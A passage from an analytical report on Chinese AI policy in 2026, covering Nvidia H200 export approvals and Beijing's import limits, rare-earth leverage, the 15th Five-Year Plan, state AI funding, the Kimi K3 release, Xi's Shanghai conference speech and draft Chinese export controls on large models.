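| Companies asked Washington for | 3.4 million | H200s and MI325Xs, December 2025 to May 2026 |
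| Washington approved | 879,000 | The same chips and months |
| Beijing would reportedly admit | Under 200,000 | H200s, as of July 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | H200s, November 2026 |
| Chips with Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each | H200s at "several" large companies, November 2026 |

Ten thousand chips at each of several companies adds up to between 30,000 and 100,000. Intermediaries brought in more by indirect routes, but Reuters's sources described these quantities as small. So probably fewer than 100,000 H200s reached mainland China through approved channels by December 2026, at most about a ninth of the number Washington approved. Nobody has published an exact count.

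The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is harder to believe. In August Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no data-centre chip revenue from China, but it sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $1 billion. If the revenue from those two quarters covered 600,000 chips, each sold for less than $6,000. Yet Chinese companies were ordering a much weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of nearly $12,000. Either the count is too high or Nvidia has not yet booked the sale of most of these chips.

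Beijing's refusal doesn't depend on that number, however. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times. The chips in Hong Kong are also not much use there because the city can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts before cooling.

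On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal that drew attention to the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and members of Congress were demanding tighter controls. The scandal and the pressure from Congress seem as likely to explain the halt as Beijing's import limits. Huang returned on 23 November, but The Korea Times' account from early December mentions no restart of shipments.

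### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese AI companies wanted far more American chips than either government allowed them to buy. Alibaba sought about 950,000 and got American approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). The United States approved the full requests of Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the car maker BYD (4,000).

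Companies may have padded these requests. Even at the price of the weaker RTX card, 950,000 chips would cost more than $11 billion, while Alibaba had promised about $17.5 billion a year for all its cloud and AI infrastructure. A company that expects Washington and then Beijing to cut its request has a strong incentive to ask for more than it needs.

Other evidence is harder to explain as padding. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of the RTX cards, which are weak enough to export legally, for more than $35 billion at list price.

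The companies even tried to influence the American rules. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. Nvidia lawyer Tim Teter told members of Congress about this on 2 December, according to a committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, but sending them suggests the companies wanted to buy Nvidia's chips, not only Huawei's.

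An analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that Chinese developers were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models" (The Standard, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, 2026). Many rented the chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. When Washington moved to close this route in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

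According to CSIS, the Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. American controls gave them their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off their supply at any time. Some of the buying of Chinese chips is therefore a precaution that companies would take without instructions from Beijing. Even so, the H200 figures show a great deal of unmet demand for Nvidia chips in 2026.

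### Rare earths as leverage

Beijing also has materials that American companies need. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in chips and weapons. Most observers saw this as retaliation for President Biden's latest chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and electronics. It widened those controls in October. Trump and Xi reached a truce at the end of that month, and in November China suspended several of the measures for a year. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes this sequence.

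China's mineral export controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, so American buyers would find antimony much easier to replace than gallium. The suspension is only partial, since China still requires general export licences and still bans sales to American military users.

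Beijing's aims are less obvious, but it seems likelier to have used its rare earths to seek tariff relief and a pause in new American restrictions than to get better AI chips. Trump approved the H200 within weeks of the truce, but Huang had already been lobbying for that for months, and if China had bargained hard for the chips, it would hardly have left them in Hong Kong.

In November 2026 Beijing had another chance to use this leverage on behalf of its AI companies. Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The pause on additional rare earth controls runs to 10 January. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese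 trade institute calls the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gives a more practical reason in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Beijing has to stop American export controls from escalating, and that bringing back the rare earth controls would end the truce.

China's leaders did not immediately use their best weapon over a rule that hurt Chinese AI companies. They may value the truce more than the lost computing power, or they may think the threat works better unused. The two-month extension is also short.

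### Why Beijing held back

Beijing could have let the H200s in from January, but it waited about half a year and then admitted a small number, while the price of the chips tripled and Chinese companies asked for many more. This is the clearest case so far of China's leaders giving up AI progress for another goal. By Chan's test of chip purchases, it is also evidence against a race to AGI.

Beijing's desire for independence from American suppliers explains most of this behaviour, especially its discouragement of H20 purchases, since Chinese chips could do much of the same work. But a government that cared only about independence would have admitted no H200s at all. Officials cared enough about strong models to make a small exception for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, in a more or less literal reading of "unless absolutely necessary".

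Officials may instead have been protecting Huawei's sales. The reported split between training and inference fits this well, since it reserves for Chinese chipmakers the work their chips can already do. Protecting Huawei is hard to separate from seeking independence, because Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve. The RTX orders could help show how committed Beijing is to either goal. If Beijing lets in 3 million American cards, it can't be guarding Huawei's market very closely or be very worried about dependence. Reuters reported the orders but not whether the cards arrived.

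Fear of tampered hardware probably played some part. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" (hidden means of controlling or spying on them). The American requirement that every H200 bound for China first pass through a US laboratory for testing gave Chinese officials another reason to worry. But this fear does not explain a limit on numbers, because if 10,000 of these chips are safe enough for ByteDance to train its best models on, another 50,000 are no more dangerous.

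Bargaining is harder to rule out as a motive. Chinese buyers ignored the H20, and within months Washington was offering a chip more than six times as powerful. Whether or not Beijing planned this, officials could have learned that refusing brings better offers. Trump has since suggested that the United States could allow Blackwell chip sales in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. If Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, it was accepting a wait of years while its companies badly needed computing power.

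All of these explanations must account for Beijing giving up less than it appears to have. While it kept H200s out of the mainland, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad, often newer ones, so officials could favour Huawei at home without depriving the best laboratories of advanced chips. The American rule of November 2026 takes much of that supply away. If Beijing still keeps H200s out once its companies can no longer rent abroad, the case that it puts independence ahead of faster AI progress will be much stronger.

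## 2026: the new five-year plan and the money behind it

In a televised speech on New Year's Eve 2025, Xi Jinping praised Chinese advances in AI and chips and called China one of the world's fastest-rising economies "in terms of innovative capacity", according to Bloomberg's *Xi touts China’s AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year’s speech* (2025). On 20 January 2026, he told ministers at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its senior officials, that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution and the early internet. He also asked for a whole-of-nation effort to clear the bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post report.

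This was stronger language than in 2018, when he called AI an important driving force of a wider technological revolution. But he named quantum computing and biotechnology beside AI as the leading frontier technologies, and he told provincial governments that they "must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". The warning covered "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced industry in general. A leader who badly wanted AI could also object to idle data centres, so the warning shows only that he did not think speed justified unlimited waste, not that he was lukewarm about AI.

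Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of a state think tank on information technology. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), never mentions AI. The omission matters less than it may seem, because "future industries" is an official category for technologies that are still far from large markets, and the only AI on the government's list is embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Nothing in the summary suggests an emergency. Xi talked about long development cycles, high market risks and the need for each region to do what suits it, and he wanted companies to lead and progress to be steady.

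### What the planners promised

The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March, and the government published it the next day. It has 62 chapters and covers everything from rural toilets to lunar exploration. Three of the chapters deal mostly with computing, data and AI. An English version is available in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from a project on Chinese legal reform. The wording varies a good deal in firmness:

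| Subject | What the planners wrote | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | "Unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs, better advanced manufacturing, high-density memory, AI chips | The strongest wording, but no targets for output or performance |
| Computing clusters | Faster building of national computing hubs, and feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters | Firm on the hubs, undecided on the largest clusters |
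| Models | New model designs, more efficient ways to train and run models, AI agents, groups of cooperating machines | Encouragement without dates |
| General AI | Exploring paths towards it | One clause, with no date or budget |
| Open source | A stronger open-source system at home and open-source communities worldwide | General support |
| Safety | Registration of algorithms, security assessments, risk management over a system's whole life | Mostly extends existing rules |

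The passage on ultra-large clusters is the most useful for judging whether China is racing. In August 2025 the State Council called for very large clusters in its AI+ plan. Seven months later the planners wrote that the government would *lunzheng* their construction, a verb that means to examine whether and how to proceed with something. A government racing towards AGI would probably have settled this question already. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts the clusters among the signs of a more ambitious policy, and they may well become one.

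The planners were more definite about using existing chips better. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that they hope to use a national network to send work to data centres with spare capacity, take back central control over where new data centres go, and have more organisations rent computing from big cloud companies instead of buying their own machines. About 28 percent of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, by one state think tank's measure, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. Schaefer thinks the state can do a lot to reduce waste but little more to speed up chip development, which Schaefer considers an engineering problem now. The planners evidently think the state can do more on chips, because they used their strongest language there.

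They also asked the makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications to coordinate their work. This is a practical response to the American controls. When engineers tune a model for a Huawei chip, it loses less performance by running on that chip, and the chip's designers learn what models need.

The plan offers only general support for open source. Premier Li Qiang was more boastful in his annual report to the same legislature, claiming that Chinese models led the world in open-source AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, points out that nothing in the plan would stop a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

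The safety passages repeat much of what Xi said at the April 2025 study session, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article, notes that the passages are detailed for a document about the economy but name few dangers. The planners list data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They give more attention to jobs, asking officials to respond to AI's effects on employment and strengthen its "employment-creating potential" while keeping urban unemployment below 5.5 percent.

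According to the defence publisher Janes, the military chapters also prioritise "intelligentised" warfare, which combines AI with unmanned systems and networks.

### Beside quantum technology, biotechnology and energy

The plan lists AI first among strategic frontier technologies, ahead of quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. AI is also first of the eight fields in the plan's box on frontier science. The others include nuclear fusion, brain research and deep space.

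A second list is better evidence of how hard the state intends to push. It names the fields in which officials should take "unconventional measures": chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) nevertheless reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and quantum technology. The Chinese text published by Xinhua doesn't support this for AI research. It uses *chaochanggui*, the word translated as both "unconventional" and "extraordinary", for AI only in a passage that tells universities to open courses in AI and chips unusually quickly.

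Success on the second list would still help AI, since Chinese AI companies most lack chips and basic software. The planners may have left AI off because private companies were already building good models without emergency help. Whatever the reason, the state reserved its most urgent instructions for the inputs to AI and for other industries that depend on foreign suppliers.

Unlike AI, energy also has numerical targets. The government must raise the share of non-fossil energy from 21.7 to 25 percent by 2030, and it plans about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power. None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which is due to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent. The planners class this figure as expected, whereas the targets for energy, grain and forest cover are binding. They also want research spending to grow by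 more than 7 percent a year, the same target as in the previous plan and less than the 9.1 percent growth of 2025.

AI has a special position in the plan because it is meant to be used across other sectors. The chapter on AI+ extends it to farming, factories, schools, clinics and government offices, and neither quantum technology nor biotechnology has a comparable chapter. Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, which is a reasonable description of the text. But this breadth also means that AI's success depends on thousands of officials and managers who have other duties.

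This helps explain why two analysts described Beijing's approach so differently. Shortly before the legislature met, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote of an "all-in embrace" of AI (Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*). After the plan came out, Chen (2026), a columnist for the business magazine Caixin, wrote in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* that the plan's tone was "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had built seven of the world's 28 strongest language models. According to Caixin's summary of the column, the main reason for the caution is the threat to jobs. Arcesati is right about how widely the government wants to use AI, but Chen is right about the frontier, where the planners mostly encourage and explore.

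The economic forecast also resembled an earlier target. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, said in March that the output of AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same 2030 target for AI-related industries in 2017. The definitions may differ, but the government does not seem to have raised the figure after the release of ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

### Why counts of "AI" run from 30 to 52

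Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the 2021 plan. AI Safety in China counted 30 in the new plan. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* reported more than 50 in the draft that delegates received. A Xinhua article summarised in Chinascope's *“China Speed” Lights Up the Global AI Development Map* reported 16 uses of the word "intelligent" in the draft.

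The plan's boxes probably account for most of the difference between 30 and 52. Xinhua's online version shows them as pictures, so a search of the page misses them. The running text of the first 47 chapters uses the Chinese term for artificial intelligence 30 times. The box on AI+ adds about 20 mentions in the English translation, partly because each of its six headings begins with "AI+". Translators also add mentions when they write "AI agents" for a Chinese word that means only "intelligent agents".

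The rise from six mentions is too large to be an accident of counting, and it fits the other evidence that AI became more important between 2021 and 2026. The total shows little else. The word for culture appears more than 50 times in the same 47 chapters, well ahead of AI. A heading also counts as much as an order to build something, and an instruction to officials to limit the harm to jobs counts as much as one to speed up.

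### One clause on general AI

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan's Chinese phrase is *tongyong* AI, which can mean either "general" or "general-purpose" AI. The State Council used the same expression in 2017 when it listed certain mathematical models as a subject for basic research. Trivium's claim to a first mention therefore depends on having a reason to read *tongyong* as "general" in 2026 but "general-purpose" in 2017.

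In 2017 the phrase described a kind of model to study, but in 2026 the planners wrote of exploring paths of development towards *tongyong* AI as a goal. The phrase now most likely refers to something more advanced than the general-purpose large models that companies already sell, though not necessarily to what American laboratories mean by AGI. The planners listed those models separately, as Qian noted, and would not need to explore paths towards something that already exists.

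The plan's verb for AGI, "explore", is weak. EUCLERA's translators wrote "actively exploring", but the Chinese has no "actively". The planners use the same verb for longer compulsory schooling and changes to capital gains tax, which the government is considering but has not decided on. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes in the DigiChina collection that the premier's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. Since AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the plan for the year, she reasons, officials regard it as a long-term research subject.

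Costigan thinks this clause is as close as the plan comes to AGI, but under brain science the planners also promise to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". That is a firmer commitment than exploring, and it suits the state-backed scientists who hope to reach general intelligence by imitating the brain. It appears in a list of scientific projects beside new treatments for brain disease, far from the passages on computing clusters. Together the two phrases show that general intelligence has an accepted place in Chinese science policy, but they are not evidence that the leaders were organising the economy around it.

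### Where the 184 billion dollars went

The best estimate of what the state has put into AI comes from Beraja and colleagues, who calculated that government guidance funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

The calculation was difficult because the funds rarely invest directly. A city's fund may buy a share of a second fund, which buys a share of a third, and only the third invests in a company. Nearly three quarters of the money went through such intermediaries. The economists matched lists of state funds from commercial databases with the official register of companies, which records shareholders. They then followed each chain of ownership through up to four layers and traced more than 90 percent of the money to companies that made or sold something.

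Their definition of AI was broad. A company qualified if its registered business description contained a keyword such as "artificial intelligence", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". Some 1.4 million companies did, and many of them must have had little to do with what most people now call AI. (Stanford SCCEI's summary wrongly reports that all 1.4 million received money, but only 9,623 did.) The funds also mixed tax revenue and income from land sales with money from state companies and banks, so the $184 billion is not what the finance ministry spent.

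Most of this investment came after 2015. If nearly all of it did, it averaged about $20 billion a year. Acharya and Arnold estimated $2 billion to $8 billion for guidance funds in 2018, using a much narrower definition of AI. The annual figure for AI in the usual sense is probably closer to their estimate than to $20 billion.

State funds put 23 percent of the money they invested into AI companies, broadly defined, compared with 21 percent for private funds. If the leadership had told its funds to put AI ahead of everything else, the gap should have been much wider. State funds followed roughly the same trends as the market, at least until 2023.

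### The funds of 2025

The government has since become more specific about AI. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, the industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Later that year, the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund. Most of the figures below come from *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang's article based on interviews with Chinese investors.

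| Source of money | Headline sum | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds by the end of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | Target of 10.39 trillion yuan | 6.44 trillion committed, an unknown part of it paid in |
| Third round of the Big Fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI companies, with part of the money taken from the Big Fund's third round |
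| National venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | 100 billion from the state, the rest hoped for from regions and private investors |
| Bank of China's programme, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Loans, equity and insurance for AI, chips, robotics and related industries |

Guidance funds were still raising far less than their targets, as in 2018. According to CSET's *In & Out of China*, officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds by 2022 with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan, but a report the following year found that they had raised only 6.51 trillion.

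The headline figure for the trillion-yuan fund can mislead. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that officials wanted the fund to "drive nearly one trillion yuan" of regional and private capital into technology. State funds of this kind nominally run for 15 to 20 years. Spread evenly over 20 years, a trillion yuan is 50 billion a year, or about $7 billion, and that has to cover chips, quantum technology and medicines as well as AI. If AI received a quarter, roughly its share of earlier funds, it would get less than $2 billion a year, assuming that private investors contribute at all.

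The national AI fund is smaller than the chip industry's Big Fund, but it is better evidence of a change in priority, because AI had no national fund of its own until 2025, while chips have had one since 2014. The AI fund has about a sixth of the money in the Big Fund's latest round, and some of its money came from that round, so adding the two together would count that money twice. Alibaba alone has promised to spend more than six times the AI fund's total on cloud and AI infrastructure.

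### From Beijing to a start-up

According to Wang, the 2025 fund pays into three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Each of these pays into smaller funds, usually run by private managers, who choose the companies. The central government can wait 20 years for a return, but people further down the chain need one sooner.

Local officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that will show results before they leave. Many require a company to spend part of the money in their own area, even if it would do better research elsewhere. Private managers also put pressure on companies. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture deals include a clause that forces the company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. In about two thirds of these deals, the founder is personally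 liable.

A laboratory pursuing an uncertain route to general intelligence would find these terms very hard to accept, but a company making robots for a local factory might manage them. The way the state funds AI therefore favours applications, despite what Xi says about breakthroughs in theory.

State investors have become much more important to Chinese start-ups. In 2024 they supplied 82 percent of new contributions to venture funds, according to Wang. Their large share is weak evidence that Beijing had raised AI's priority, because other investors were leaving. Deals involving foreigners fell from 54.8 percent of the total value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, after relations with Washington worsened and Beijing cracked down on its technology companies. Local governments also set up fewer new funds each year after 2019 than before.

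### Support outside the funds

Much of the state's help comes through purchases and subsidies instead of funds. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 percent cheaper than their real price when officials compare bids. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina collection that power subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. These measures reward buyers for choosing Chinese hardware, so they promote independence from foreign suppliers as much as they promote AI.

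Some cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a small company's bill for rented computing power. The plan supports this kind of help by encouraging governments to buy computing services and calling on them to lower computing costs for small firms. A city pays only when a company uses a voucher, so the value it announces is the most it will spend.

The state also funds AI through the companies it owns. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the agency that supervises the largest of them, told them to become key providers of AI computing, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). Their accounts will record what they build as ordinary investment, and no list of AI funds will include it. The sum could be large, which is a good reason to treat every estimate of Chinese state spending on AI as incomplete.

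State banks are also lending more. Triolo reports that some large banks aimed in March 2026 to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had already reached 3.63 trillion yuan. The borrowers work in every branch of technology, not only AI.

Research budgets are just as easy to misread. In testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2024) lists about $30 billion for basic research in 2023 from the country's two largest funders, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation. That figure covers all the sciences, not only AI. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the foundation announced six basic research projects on generative AI.

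### What the waste buys

Much of the money has gone into unneeded projects. Local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the finished ones stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have since dropped more than 100 projects. By mid-2023 Chinese companies had released at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed in the two years to 2026. Xi's January warning was aimed at this kind of waste, and Beijing repeated it in October.

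Wang argues that the waste is part of how Chinese industrial policy succeeds. About 500 electric car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars so cheaply that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Competition among AI companies has similarly cut the price of using a Chinese model by more than 90 percent. Customers of China's public clouds used models nearly five times as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024.

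The comparison is persuasive for the spread of AI, the subject of most of the plan, but less so for the most advanced models. A surplus of car factories makes cars cheaper, but a surplus of small data centres doesn't add up to one large cluster. The chips in idle data centres might have been more useful to the few laboratories that were short of them.

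## July to December 2026: Xi speaks publicly, Kimi K3 appears and both sides add controls

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, could have used those idle chips. In mid-July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. In blind tests run by the AI evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's general ranking for text. Axios warned that the model had been out for only hours and that early tests might overstate its performance on ordinary work. K3 was also more expensive than earlier Chinese models, at about $12 per million tokens.

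### Kimi K3 in Washington and Beijing

K3 became a political event partly because of its release date. Axios dates the release to Thursday 16 July and Reuters to Friday 17 July, probably because of the time difference. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that Friday. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the release "seemingly coordinated" with the speech. The timing suggests coordination, but Moonshot would have had its own reasons to launch a strong new model at China's largest AI event. One contributor, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, found Moonshot's stand "relatively barebones", which is not how one would expect the state to display a national champion.

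In Washington, K3 revived the alarm that DeepSeek had caused 18 months earlier. Sacks describes a "firestorm" among policymakers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the American laboratories were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. But an executive might lobby against them purely for fear of misuse, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

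Moonshot was preparing to give away the weights of K3, China's most admired model, while the government was deciding whether companies should be free to do that. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials had been holding closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks were still going on days after the speech, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

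### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi had never attended the conference in person before (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes for DigiChina that his richest earlier remarks on AI had come from Politburo study sessions. This time state media published the whole speech. But Xi was speaking to foreign guests, including the UN secretary-general and the prime minister of Thailand, so the text is better evidence of what he wants other governments to believe than of what he tells his own ministers.

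In the official English text of his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He asked countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to build the same kind of monitoring and emergency systems that he had described to the Politburo in 2025. He also valued China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more. The 2017 plan had set the same amount as the 2030 target for the core AI industry. China met the target four years early if the two categories are the same, but they may not be.

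The conference also produced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-created body based in Shanghai, which signed up 29 member countries the day before the speech, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand training places a year is not much for the whole developing world, and none of these promises would cost Beijing much money.

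### What the specialists heard

Xi's support for open source mattered because many people doubted that companies would keep releasing open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gives two reasons for the doubt. Larger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue and may stop giving them away, and stronger open models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer thinks Xi accepts the risk because cheap, open Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology.

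Jensen Huang makes the same argument for selling Nvidia chips to China, with the countries reversed. It is probably weaker for open models than for chips, because a foreign company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Beijing later decides. The company would depend on China only for the next version.

Commentators disagree less about WAICO, although none is sure it will work. Schaefer calls it a bid to compete with Washington over the rules for AI and notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies were not very successful. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks WAICO shouldn't be judged by its appeal to American officials, since most countries have no leading laboratory and fear being left out. But she doubts Beijing's talk of respecting every culture, citing Taiwan, which is building its own language model to avoid depending on Chinese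 ones. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Reuters that the speech was also a warning that China would not let anyone tell it what to do with AI.

The sharpest disagreement is about safety. Arcesati says the speech was the first known time Xi described *shikong*, or loss of control, as a risk of AI in particular, though the official English translation of the passage doesn't use the phrase. In January, he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general. Arcesati is cautious about what Xi meant, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad meaning, in which people keep their own judgment and power in an age of AI. Western researchers who write about loss of control usually mean a superintelligent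 system that nobody can stop.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pays more attention to where Xi placed safety in the speech than to the phrase itself. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only out of duty, but here it came second of four points, and Xi had discussed it at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Beijing saw the dangers of powerful models as remote while Chinese models lagged, and that this changed as they approached the frontier. A government that wants to lead on AI rules also has to show foreigners that it shares their worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere.

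Chinese officials repeated the new language. In September the Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump included the words "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In October a commerce ministry spokesperson spoke of the risk that AI might spread and escape control. The repetition shows that Xi's wording has become standard official language, but not that anyone is spending more on safety research. Arcesati suggested watching for either more of that research or tighter control of the industry, and the tighter control came first.

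### The guidelines of 9 October

On 9 October, the Party and the State Council issued joint guidelines on advanced industry. They promised breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and data, and national pilot bases for industrial uses of AI, according to The Standard. They also told officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and said they would hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment.

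Xi had warned against such rushes in January, and the October text added a penalty. The penalty's effect depends on which losses count as blind. Wang defends Chinese industrial policy on the grounds that many failures produce a few very efficient survivors. An official who backs ten start-ups and loses money on nine has contributed to that process, but might also be investigated under these guidelines. A cautious official would choose an established company with a product to sell. The rule therefore probably favours the spread of existing AI over riskier research, although the same document asks for "original and disruptive" innovation.

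Robotics shows what Beijing was worried about. On 16 October a research institute under the industry ministry reported that Chinese companies working on AI for robots had raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the 73.5 billion they raised in all of 2025. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the institute put the yearly cost of running a humanoid robot at 500,000 to 700,000 yuan, far above the wages of most workers it might replace. Many robots made money by performing in public, and daily rental prices for that had fallen by 80 to 90 percent. Colville still thinks the odds favour China because it makes the hardware so well.

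### China's own export controls

On 16 October, a week after the guidelines, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. If the draft becomes final, companies will be banned from exporting 14 of the technologies and will need a licence to export the other 26.

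In recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as methods for processing rare earths, writes ChinaTalk in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would add the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
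- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, safety or number of uses.

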